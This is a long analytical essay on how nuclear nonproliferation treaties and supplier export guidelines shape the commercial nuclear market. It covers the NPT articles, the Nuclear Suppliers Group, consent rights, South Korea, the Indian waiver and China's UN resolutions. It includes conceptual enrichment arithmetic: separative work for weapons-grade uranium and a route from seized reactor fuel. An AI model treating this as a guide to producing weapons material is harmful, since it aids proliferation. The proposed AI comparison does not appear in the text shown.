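# Nuclear nonproliferation rules and the commercial position of supplier states' firms, with the comparison to tiered AI access

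## How nonproliferation rules divide the nuclear market

Nuclear nonproliferation rules are the treaties, inspection agreements and export guidelines through which governments try to keep civil nuclear trade from helping more states build nuclear weapons. They also shape the nuclear industry, because they attach conditions to the sale of reactors, fuel and the plants that make fuel. A few supplier states, whose firms export these goods and services, can offer nearly everything a nuclear power programme needs. Many more recipient states buy from them and accept the conditions.

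Recipient states have complained for decades that nonproliferation rules protect established nuclear firms. Governments that defend the rules call any commercial gain a side effect of security, and some exporters say they lose orders because of the rules. The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence too, because proposals to give states unequal rights to the most capable systems are often modeled on nuclear controls. The physics of the fuel mostly determines which parts of the nuclear trade the rules restrict.

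### Why fuel plants matter more than reactors

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to the 3–5% that most power reactors need, or to the roughly 90% needed for a weapon. In the usual method, centrifuges spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outward, and the operator passes the remaining gas, now richer in uranium-235, through machine after machine. An operator who can make reactor fuel can make weapons material with more passes through the same kind of machine.

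The industry measures and sells enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which the Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium Production* defines as a function of how much uranium a plant processes and how far it enriches it. If a plant turns a mass F of feed into masses P of product and T of depleted waste, or tails, the work is P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f). Here p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each, and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]. With tails at 0.3%, a kilogram of 4% fuel takes about 5 SWU and a kilogram of 90% uranium about 193. These figures overstate the difference between the two products, because most of the work comes at low enrichment, where there is so much uranium-238 to remove. By 4% the plant has done about two-thirds of the work towards 90%, and by 20% about nine-tenths.

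Commercial enrichment plants also have far more capacity than a weapons programme needs. Urenco's plant in the United States produces about 4.3 million SWU a year, roughly a third of US demand, according to Power Magazine. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as its benchmark for one bomb. By the formula above, producing that much would take about 5,400 SWU, or eleven hours of such a plant's capacity, though an operator would first have to rearrange the machines and get past the inspectors. Enrichment technology can also spread to other countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan sold enrichment technology and equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

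Reprocessing recovers plutonium from spent fuel, and that plutonium can go into new reactor fuel or into a weapon. A reactor converts some of its uranium-238 into plutonium while it runs. The Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025) gives the composition of spent fuel as about 95% uranium, 1% plutonium and 4% fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms. A reprocessing plant chops up the fuel, dissolves it in nitric acid and extracts the uranium and plutonium with solvents. A tonne of spent fuel contains roughly 10 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 8 kilograms.

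A power reactor that runs on imported fuel is much less useful for making a bomb than an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018) identifies enrichment and reprocessing as the key risk and recommends that states buy their fuel on the international market. The Center explains elsewhere that fuel enriched to 3–5% can't make a practical bomb, because the mass needed for a chain reaction grows as enrichment falls, until the device is too big to deliver. The plutonium in spent fuel stays mixed with fission products unless a reprocessing plant separates it.

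Some analysts think this view is too optimistic. A 2004 report hosted by Iran Watch argued that a state with a light-water reactor, the most common type, and an enrichment plant, even a covert one, could seize fresh fuel, crush the pellets, convert them back into gas and enrich it to weapons grade with a fifth of the work needed to start from natural uranium. The formula for enrichment work supports this figure if the state has fuel to spare and can leave much of the uranium-235 in the tails. A state that used its fuel more sparingly would need about a third of the work. But this route requires an enrichment plant, and misusing the spent fuel requires some means of reprocessing it. Even on this more pessimistic view, a reactor's contribution to a weapons programme therefore depends on which other plants its owner has or can hide.

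### Two classes of state

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) divides states into two legal categories. Article IX, in the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

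Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states agree not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to receive or make nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.

Article III requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspection and accounting, on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. Nuclear-weapon states have no matching duty. But no party may provide a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce weapons-relevant material, unless the material comes under safeguards. The article also requires that safeguards avoid hampering the parties' economic or technological development.

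Recipient states base their case on Article IV, which affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". All parties also undertake to facilitate, and have the right to take part in, "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Governments have never agreed on the scope of these provisions. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) records the American position that the article creates no unconditional right to transfers, and a past French argument that the right covers only non-sensitive items. Developing states in the Non-Aligned Movement read the duty to facilitate exchange much more literally.

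The four articles do not prohibit a non-nuclear-weapon state from enriching or reprocessing under safeguards, and Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all have enrichment plants. The treaty's division between states that may have weapons and states that may not therefore differs from the commercial division between states that sell fuel services and states that buy them. Export policy has had a good deal of influence on which states sell and which buy.

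### From treaty to export conditions

Article III left the phrase "especially designed or prepared" undefined, so a supplier state that read it strictly could lose orders to one that read it loosely. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen governments met as a committee in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a common reading. The committee's own history, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), lists common export procedures "on a basis of fair commercial competition" among its aims. Governments were therefore considering sales from the beginning, at least in that they did not want their own firms to lose business through caution.

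The Zangger Committee produced a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a demand for safeguards. Its members set three conditions for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT: no use in explosives, IAEA safeguards on the material concerned, and the same safeguards on any re-export.

India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed that existing controls were weak. Reitmann recounts in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that India had taken the plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. (Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium.) In 1975 seven supplier states (Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany) began meeting in London. They created a new body partly because France had not joined the NPT and so was outside the Zangger Committee. The participants published guidelines in 1978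 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 member governments.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) set out the current conditions of supply, which a recipient must accept before an export goes ahead. The most far-reaching condition dates from 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. Under it, members should supply trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state has accepted "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all its nuclear material and not just the imported items. The export clause in Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is less strict, requiring safeguards only on the material connected with a sale.

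A recipient must also promise that anyone to whom it retransfers the goods will give the same assurances it gave. The original supplier must approve any retransfer of enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water technology, or of weapons-usable material. A supplier state's power to permit or refuse what a recipient later does with supplied material or technology is called a consent right. The guidelines also call for supplier and recipient to agree, where practicable, on arrangements for reprocessing and storing weapons-usable material. A government that buys a plant or fuel on these terms can therefore still need a foreign government's agreement years after paying.

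For enrichment and reprocessing, the guidelines add a general "policy of restraint". Since a 2011 revision, reprinted by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), they have also listed minimum criteria that a recipient must meet. Members should encourage recipients to accept supplier involvement or multinational participation as an alternative to a national plant, and to take "the fullest possible advantage of the international commercial market" for fuel services. This advice has a security reason, and it also sends customers to the firms that already sell fuel.

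Members also try not to undercut one another's refusals. A government that denies a licence for a dual-use item, one with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, notifies the others, and a member that receives the same request consults that government before approving it. Without this, Reitmann notes, a buyer could "shop around" until some exporter agreed. The second government only has to consult, and may still approve the sale.

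When a utility in a non-nuclear-weapon state orders a reactor vessel, which is on the trigger list, the manufacturer applies to its own government for an export licence. Officials check that the buyer's country has a full-scope safeguards agreement in force and obtain formal assurances from its government on explosive use, physical protection and retransfer. They must also judge that the sale would not contribute to proliferation, and they can decide against a state on this ground even if it belongs to the NPT. Supplier states may add their own conditions. The United States, for instance, uses bilateral nuclear cooperation treaties called "123 agreements". Maletta and colleagues count 25 of them, covering 49 countries.

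The NSG guidelines are voluntary. In its account of itself, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026 as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group stresses that it has no mechanism for limiting supply and takes no collective decisions on licences. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* notes that the group also has no formal means of enforcing the guidelines, and members have bent them. Russia sold fuel to India, and China sold reactors to Pakistan, under exceptions for reactor safety or for contracts that predated the 1992 rule. Other members thought these exceptions did not apply. In 2008 the group itself exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards.

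### Where the restrictions fall

The controls are stricter for some stages of the nuclear fuel cycle than for others. The trigger list does not cover mining equipment, while the tightest restrictions apply to enrichment and reprocessing plants.

| Step | What happens | Treatment under the NSG guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | Ore becomes uranium oxide | No entry for mines; the uranium itself needs safeguards above 500 kg a year to one country |
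| Conversion | Oxide becomes uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use | Ordinary conditions: safeguards, assurances, retransfer rules |
| Enrichment | The uranium-235 share rises to 3–5% | **Ordinary conditions plus restraint and supplier consent to retransfer** |
| Fuel fabrication | Pellets go into rods and rods into assemblies | Ordinary conditions |
| Reactor | Fuel produces heat and some plutonium | Ordinary conditions |
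| Storage or disposal | Spent fuel cools in pools or casks | No entry for storage sites; the plutonium inside remains a controlled material |
| Reprocessing | Plutonium and uranium come out of spent fuel | **Ordinary conditions plus restraint and supplier consent to retransfer** |

The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* notes that the Canadian Candu design runs on natural uranium. The design therefore needs no enrichment, but it does need heavy water, and heavy water production plants also fall under the consent rule. Membership of the NSG does not make a state a major seller. The group says most of its members lack a self-sufficient fuel cycle, import heavily, and must give the same assurances as non-members.

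A handful of firms recur in the argument over who gains from these rules:

- Westinghouse, an American company that the Canadian firms Brookfield and Cameco bought in 2023, sells the AP1000 reactor and fuel assemblies.
- Areva, under French state control, once covered nearly the whole chain. After heavy losses the government broke it up. Orano, in which the state holds a majority, mines, converts, enriches and reprocesses. Framatome, which the state utility EDF controls, makes reactor equipment and fuel assemblies.
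- Urenco sells enrichment. British, Dutch and West German ministers agreed to create it in March 1969, as WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, recounts. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the remainder.
- Rosatom, a Russian state corporation, sells reactors, enrichment, fuel and spent-fuel services.
- China National Nuclear Corporation, which the Chinese state owns, builds the Hualong One reactor and enriches uranium.
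- Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), majority-owned by the South Korean state, and its subsidiary Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) sell the APR1400 reactor. Neither enriches uranium.

Only Orano, Urenco, Rosatom and the Chinese corporation enrich uranium, and each is wholly or partly government-owned. If restraint on enrichment technology keeps a newcomer out, those four have one less competitor. For Westinghouse and the Korean firms, the rules are mainly conditions on their own exports.

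Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) to measure how far a few sellers dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage shares, so it is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. US antitrust agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

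## The recipient states' case that the rules protect incumbent suppliers

The governments with stakes in the four main enrichment firms all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so they help set the terms on which anyone else can buy enrichment technology. Recipient states argue that export controls bar newcomers from the most closely held parts of the industry, and that consent rights keep buyers dependent long after a sale. They also object that only states without nuclear weapons face compulsory inspection and the risk of losing trade secrets to inspectors, and that suppliers bend their own rules when they want an order.

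Maletta and colleagues record that many developing states call the group a "cartel". A supplier cartel here means sellers who agree on what they will supply and on what conditions, whether or not they also fix prices. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, found in archives from the 1970s that members were anxious to avoid looking like a cartel. In 1977 French officials doubted the value of another meeting, partly because it would revive the feeling among outsiders that the suppliers were ganging up on them.

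### Rich rivals at the treaty talks

American allies with their own nuclear industries were the first governments to press the commercial complaint. In January 1967 the United States showed several of them a draft safeguards article for the Non-Proliferation Treaty that would require every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, but would require no inspections in the nuclear-weapon states. The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a declassified official history, traces the dispute through diplomatic cables.

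West Germany worried that inspections under the treaty would expose its nuclear industry to espionage. The American ambassador in Bonn predicted that the Germans would object to East European inspectors in their plants, and Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, raised industrial espionage with American officials that February and March. A German note asked for a binding Soviet assurance that the treaty would protect West Germany's nuclear research and industry against "inadmissible intervention". The government also suspected that weapons work gave the nuclear powers' civil firms a technical lead that the treaty would make permanent.

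Italy's ambassador warned of "permanent inferiority" for countries close to a nuclear capability. Canada, which sold reactors and uranium, feared a commercial disadvantage if its competitors escaped inspection. Japanese industry disliked the IAEA's existing procedures and worried that the Soviet Union could use the treaty to demand inspection of every facility. The ambassador in Geneva argued that checking the flow of nuclear material was enough.

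France posed a particular competitive problem for Germany and Italy. All three belonged to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which already ran its own inspections. But France had nuclear weapons and did not intend to sign the treaty, so its plants would not be subject to IAEA inspections, while German and Italian plants would be. A senior Italian diplomat said in September 1967 that France might then attract nuclear investment away from its neighbours, but the American official who heard this doubted it.

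American negotiators replied that a host country could refuse particular inspectors, and that two men had needed only two days to inspect the Yankee power reactor in the United States. They gave the Germans information suggesting that military work had done little for American civil industry. Foster, the chief American negotiator, also agreed that safeguards should apply only to fissionable material.

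The United States and Britain then made a larger offer. On 2 December 1967 President Johnson announced that the United States would let the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance", once safeguards under the treaty took effect. Britain made a similar offer two days later. According to a later presidential message, published by The American Presidency Project, the American offer was meant to show that safeguards would not put any nation at a commercial disadvantage.

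In the House of Lords debate that day (Hansard, 1967), the minister said he thought the main issue was that inspectors might pick up commercial information. He admitted that inspection could be expensive. Lord Carrington, for the opposition, replied that if Britain exempted the only activity anyone would want to hide, "in practice you are not doing very much". This was a fair point about weapons, but it didn't address the commercial complaint, because a German manufacturer wanted its British competitor's civil plant inspected, and the offer covered civil plants.

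The offers helped but did not end the argument. Brandt called Johnson's announcement a significant step towards equality, and Canada had already said it would reconsider its objections if Washington and London made such a pledge. But on 6 December West Germany was still asking NATO for "reciprocal and non-discriminatory" safeguards, according to the second part of the official history, also released by the U.S. Department of State (2018). Italy reserved its position on all three drafts then under discussion. The Soviet Union refused inspection of its own plants, and the American and British promises could not bind France.

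Some American officials privately conceded the point about fairness. One, Philip Farley, wrote that month that the safeguards article added a discriminatory element and gave only "marginal additional assurance", and he proposed replacing it with a statement of good intentions. The US arms control agency answered that non-nuclear states needed safeguards to reassure them about one another, citing Egyptian suspicions of Israel. This is a good reply to the claim that inspection serves only the powerful, but it does not explain why competitors in the nuclear-weapon states should be exempt from inspection.

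In practice, the five nuclear-weapon states have mostly avoided IAEA inspection. *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013), by the nuclear trade analyst Mark Hibbs, reports that all five eventually signed voluntary agreements with the agency, but that these give inspectors far less access than they have elsewhere. The American and British texts come close to Johnson's promise on paper, while the other three are narrower. The agency has seldom used even the access it has, because inspections cost money and it would learn little from checking states that already have bombs. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that covering about 875 sites in the five states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, compared with the 8,200 the IAEA was then using worldwide.

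The legal inequality is therefore real and has lasted, but evidence that it cost anyone much business is harder to find. Urenco has enriched uranium for decades in Germany and the Netherlands, where inspection is compulsory, and it became one of the four main sellers. The negotiators had also reduced the burden with the clause against hampering economic development and another that lets states negotiate with the IAEA as a group, as Euratom's members did. West Germany and Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

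### What Article IV promises

The developing states that took up the complaint base it less on industrial secrecy than on Article IV, which affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc made up largely of developing countries, reads the article as entitling its members to training, research and material support without discrimination. It considers export restrictions on peaceful trade "inconsistent" with the treaty and wants agreements negotiated among all states to replace rules written by a group of supplier states. According to a United Nations transcript, Iran's delegate told a treaty committee that measures against proliferation "shall in no way restrict" the right to peaceful use.

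The United States takes nearly the opposite view. Maletta and colleagues summarise its statement to the 2005 review conference as saying that the supplier decides whether a proposed transfer fits the treaty's non-proliferation aims. The French position lies between these two. A 2004 paper limited the right to non-sensitive items but suggested that the suppliers review their rules to avoid "unduly stringent" treatment of ordinary equipment.

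None of these readings fully fits the treaty's text. Parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible" exchange, which is a weaker duty than having to sell any particular machine. A supplier required to hand over centrifuges on request could hardly keep its promise not to help others build weapons. But if a supplier may refuse any transfer on grounds it chooses, the undertaking requires little of it. The French distinction is sensible policy, but the treaty never mentions sensitive technology.

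The same disagreement extends to inspection. In 1997, after Iraq and North Korea had hidden nuclear work from inspectors, the IAEA approved a model "additional protocol", a voluntary agreement that gives it more information and access to look for undeclared activities. By the end of 2024, 142 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards had one in force. Several supplier states want to require it for all new nuclear supply. Non-Aligned governments answer that the treaty requires only the original safeguards. Egypt has rejected the protocol as a condition for cooperation, and Brazil has called it an unnecessary burden while the nuclear-weapon states do so little to disarm.

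Even on its broadest reading, Article IV gives states a right to develop enrichment at home but does not oblige an existing enricher to create its own competitor. The recipients have a stronger argument against suppliers coordinating their refusals. It would be ordinary business for each firm to decide separately not to sell its centrifuges, but when their governments agree on common conditions for refusing, it looks more like collusion, whatever the motive.

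### The 2011 conditions on enrichment and reprocessing

The suppliers came close to closing the market formally. After the exposure of A.Q. Khan's smuggling in 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to ban transfers of enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have it. The ban would have fixed the list of states able to buy such technology, and nearly every other member objected. The story is in Hibbs's *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011). Washington gave up the idea in 2008 and joined the others in drafting criteria, which the group adopted in June 2011. To obtain this technology a recipient must now:

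- belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it fully;
- have comprehensive safeguards in force, with no outstanding IAEA finding of a breach;
- report on its own export controls, as the UN Security Council requires of all states;
- meet international nuclear safety standards;
- sign an agreement with the supplier that covers retransfer and keeps safeguards in place permanently.

Much of the resistance came from members of the group that had plans for nuclear power or wanted to keep the option of making their own fuel. Turkey objected to a draft under which exporters would consider "general conditions of stability and security" and judge whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting the technology. Turkey borders Iraq and Syria, and a supplier might have applied those tests against it. The group deleted both phrases, and Turkey dropped its objection. But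 the final text allows suppliers to weigh "any relevant factors" at their national discretion, and Hibbs concluded that the deletion changed nothing of substance.

Members also disagreed over the additional protocol. The draft required it but accepted a regional inspection arrangement in its place, to suit Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through a joint agency and had not signed the protocol. South Africa objected to making a voluntary commitment compulsory. Other members, and some IAEA officials, disliked the suggestion that the joint agency was as good as the protocol. As a compromise, members removed the protocol from the list of conditions a recipient must meet and instead directed suppliers to require it, with appropriate regional arrangements acceptable in the meantime. Brazil read this as an exemption. Hibbs thought Brazil's reading would make little difference, because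 no holder of the technology was likely to sell it to Brazil or Argentina anyway.

This history gives some support to both sides. A pure sellers' cartel would not need the consent of Turkey, South Africa and Brazil, and these states defeated the ban. But the commercial result was much the same as if the ban had passed. Since 1978, Hibbs notes, members have willingly transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology very rarely, and mostly to states that already had it.

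The suppliers reply that they rarely refuse exports. The group said in 2022 that few treaty members had been denied items on its lists, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. It publishes no figures to verify this. European Union governments do publish figures. In 2022 they issued 813 denials across all dual-use goods, worth 0.04% of the union's exports by value. Maletta and colleagues add that studies of why countries fail to complete nuclear power programmes mostly attribute the failures to domestic politics and economics.

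This evidence is useful for reactors, pumps and valves but of little use for centrifuges, because a government that knows it will be refused doesn't apply. The claim that the rules bar entry is therefore strong for two stages of the fuel cycle and weak for the rest. The economist Geoffrey Rothwell has studied whether the barrier also raises prices for enrichment.

### South Korea and the right to refuse consent

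South Korea has the strongest current grievance about dependence on foreign suppliers. It runs more than two dozen reactors and has built four in the United Arab Emirates, but it imports all its enriched uranium. Under its 2015 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it may not enrich American-supplied uranium or reprocess fuel covered by the agreement without American consent. The agreement allows some early research on a form of reprocessing and created a joint commission through which Seoul can ask for permission to enrich uranium to below 20%.

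The consent right matters commercially because South Korea competes with Rosatom, which can sell a reactor with fuel enriched in its own plants and sometimes take back the spent fuel. Korean firms have to buy enrichment from other suppliers, which may include Rosatom. Storage pools at some Korean plants will also begin to fill up from about 2030, which is one reason for the interest in reprocessing. Koreans can point to Japan, which has its own enrichment plant and received long-term American consent to reprocess in 1988.

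Washington has security reasons for its reluctance. In a 1992 joint declaration, North and South Korea promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants, but the North broke that promise long ago. In 2004 Seoul disclosed that its scientists had carried out small enrichment experiments without telling the IAEA. In opinion polls, a majority of South Koreans have regularly favoured having nuclear weapons.

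The American position shifted in November 2025. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Lee, the two governments said in a joint statement that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. This support was subject to the 2015 agreement and American law, and the statement did not set a date or name a plant. It opened the way to negotiations, but South Korea still needed American consent to enrich uranium supplied by the United States.

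The complaint partly fits South Korea, which has kept its commitments to buyers, built reactors abroad and accepted full inspection, but still needs a competitor's government to approve its fuel plans. The charge that the consent right exists to protect American sales fits less well, because South Korea buys most of its enrichment from European and Russian firms, which would lose the most business if it built its own plant. Westinghouse does compete with the Korean reactor builders, however, and would face a stronger rival. A fuel bank, which keeps enriched uranium in reserve for a country whose supplier cuts it off, would protect South Korea against a political embargo but would not let it sell its own fuel.

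### The exception for India

India's case is a test of the claim that suppliers bend the rules for a sale, because they created the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to an Indian nuclear test. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested weapons again in 1998. Under the group's 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards, it could buy almost nothing from members. In September 2008 the group exempted India at the request of the United States, France and Russia, which all had reactors to sell. India could then import reactors and fuel for its inspected civil plants while continuing to make weapons in others. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported in 2011 that the deal could bring American firms billions of dollars in business.

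Pakistan has long objected that suppliers give India special treatment. Any of the treaty's members without nuclear weapons could make the same objection. Brazil and South Africa, for example, gave up the option of nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear material, but India gained access to the same reactor market without doing either.

By the start of 2026 no American company had signed a contract to build a power reactor in India, although the waiver's American sponsors had expected sales. Westinghouse had spent years discussing six AP1000 reactors at Kovvada, on the east coast, and had gone through bankruptcy in the meantime. The French utility EDF had made an offer for six large reactors at Jaitapur but had no construction contract either. Russia was already building two reactors at Kudankulam under an agreement that predated the 1992 rule, and after the waiver it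 won orders for four more there.

India's own law caused much of the difficulty. Unlike most countries' laws, a 2010 act exposed equipment suppliers to claims after an accident, and Western firms would not accept the risk. In December 2025 the Indian parliament replaced the act with one that removed most of this exposure and opened the sector to private companies. Earlier that year, the US government had also allowed Holtec, an American firm, to share its small-reactor design with Indian partners. These changes made sales more likely, although permission to share a design is only an early step toward an order.

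Commerce may still have influenced the decision despite the poor sales, since governments can act in the hope of orders that never come. But the Bush administration also wanted India as a strategic partner, and the exception did not extend to the most dangerous technology. American officials told the Senate in 2005 that they did not intend to supply enrichment or reprocessing technology, and the waiver kept the existing restraint on such transfers. The 2011 criteria then made India ineligible for them by requiring treaty membership. One diplomat who had attended the group's meeting told Dawn that the change affected India's image but would have little practical effect, because India had not been seeking this technology from members and none had intended to sell it. The suppliers therefore relaxed their rules for a large and friendly customer, but only for goods they were willing to sell.

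India had earlier supplied the best-known slogan against the arrangement. After the 1998 tests Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister later that year, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that the treaty had permanently divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and that India would not accept being a have-not. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" at the UN General Assembly in 2005 to defend his country's enrichment programme. He claimed to want only fuel, whereas Singh had mainly been defending a right to weapons.

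The phrase is partly apt as a description of the treaty. A state's class depends on whether it exploded a bomb before 1967, and good conduct cannot change it. But apartheid sorted people by race and without their consent, whereas states chose to join the treaty, and its lower class includes West Germany, Italy and Japan while its upper class includes China. The phrase is also a poor guide to the nuclear market, where non-nuclear-weapon states such as Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea are among the sellers. It has force because the division is permanent. The waiver for India made that grievance worse, because the only way a state had found to get civil supply without giving up its weapons was to stay outside the treaty.

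### China's resolutions and the 2026 conference

China now backs this complaint at the United Nations. In 2021, 2022 and 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolutions that China had submitted on "promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses", which cover chemical and biological technology as well as nuclear. In them, the Assembly affirmed that measures against proliferation should not limit access to technology for peaceful purposes, and criticised "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries.

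| Resolution | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 |

The opposition stayed at 53 votes while support grew by 27, so on balance China's new votes came from states that had abstained or not voted before. China sought these votes at a summit in Beijing in September 2024, where 53 African countries joined it in a declaration that committed them to support the next resolution.

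China is an unusual advocate for the excluded states because it is itself a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It has a vote on the guidelines, owns one of the four big enrichers, and has sold reactors to Pakistan under an exception that other members disputed. Several states and commentators think its real target is the American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and the timing is at least consistent with this. But Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and South Africa, which are also members, voted for all three resolutions. Brazil, which had just chaired the group, abstained in 2022 and voted in favour in 2024, while Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against.

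China's demands have become more modest as its support has grown. In 2022 it wanted governments to consider a universal framework negotiated in the General Assembly, and that year's resolution called for export control groups to be open to all states. The 2024 text asks only that these groups be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", but its language on restrictions is harsher. It describes them as increasing and condemns "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". A government could vote for this because of American sanctions, chip controls or vaccine patents without a strong opinion about centrifuge exports, so the vote totals overstate how many states object to the nuclear rules in particular.

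The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty took the dispute to their review conference in New York in the spring of 2026, having already set out their positions. In a 2024 working paper, the Non-Aligned states called for the removal of constraints on nuclear trade that the treaty does not require, and condemned "politically motivated" restrictions on developing countries. A group of mostly Western governments wanted tighter conditions, with the additional protocol as a precondition for new supply. On 4 May, Indonesia delivered the Non-Aligned Movement's (2026) statement on peaceful uses, which again invoked the inalienable right to nuclear energy "without discrimination". A United Nations (2026) transcript shows that another committee, which began work the same day, had export controls on its agenda.

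The conference settled none of this. It ended in deadlock over Iran, as the previous two had over other regional disputes, according to *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026). Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) still listed peaceful uses among the subjects that divided the treaty's members.

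## The security case for limiting competition among suppliers

Defenders of the rules agree with the recipients that suppliers have limited competition among themselves, and think this is the purpose of the rules. They argue that if governments let their firms sell enrichment plants on whatever terms win the order, a state that wants a bomb will eventually find a willing seller. In their view, restraint among suppliers prevents this, and any profit it brings to established firms is a side effect.

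### How buyers play suppliers off against each other

In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe tries to explain why only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, when many more seemed likely to in the mid-1970s. She divides the market into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters". The buyers she studies want either a bomb or the means to make one at short notice. She calls a state with those means a hedger, which by her definition must have an enrichment or reprocessing plant. She counts states as suppliers, not firms, because a firm can't export without its government's approval. The thwarters are the great powers, since only they have the economic and military weight to limit what others sell.

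In her account, suppliers want market share above all, and each order that one wins is lost to the others. A buyer can exploit this by starting a bidding war. She calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose from 210 combinations of four to set against each other. Even a buyer who talks to only one supplier benefits, because that supplier knows that rivals are waiting. Competition lowers the price, which leaves more money for a military programme. It can also get the buyer a better product, such as a larger reactor, which makes more plutonium as well as more electricity. Most seriously, it weakens the conditions of supply, because a supplier that insists on strict inspections can lose the contract to one that doesn't.

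India used competition among suppliers well in the 1950s. Homi Bhabha, who ran its atomic energy commission, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials then refused to confirm or deny that they had a Soviet deal. They also let the British know about their talks with France, and Britain supplied the design for India's first reactor on better terms than the French had offered. Romania tried the same approach a decade later. Canada put together such a generous package that the head of its own state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!"

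A cartel, in Gheorghe's sense, limits competition among suppliers in two ways. Members stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, with occasional exceptions for states that already have them. They also require comprehensive safeguards, including inspections, on what they do sell, so that no supplier can win an order by offering weaker ones. Members still sell reactors because a state can't get weapons material from them without one of those plants. Buyers can still bargain over the price of a reactor.

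The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not always work the way she describes. She writes that a transfer does not go ahead if even one member opposes it, but Russia's fuel sales to India went ahead despite objections.

In her theory, great powers find it easier to run a cartel when there are few of them and they are not intense rivals. A single dominant power can impose terms on the suppliers. Two superpowers can run a cartel if relations between them are tolerable, because each can discipline the suppliers in its own camp. Several great powers in fierce competition do worst, since each has reasons to undermine the others and any one can block a common rule.

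### What the count of nuclear states can show

To test this, Gheorghe traced the supplier of every research reactor, power reactor, and enrichment or reprocessing plant in the world, about 1,700 facilities. She then compared the trade with the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons in each of three periods.

| Period | Relations among the great powers | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
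| 1945–1974 | Two superpowers, intense rivalry, no cartel | Seven |
| 1975–1990 | Two superpowers, milder rivalry, Nuclear Suppliers Group in place | Two |
| 1991–2014 | One superpower, stronger group | Net zero: North Korea joined and South Africa gave up its weapons |

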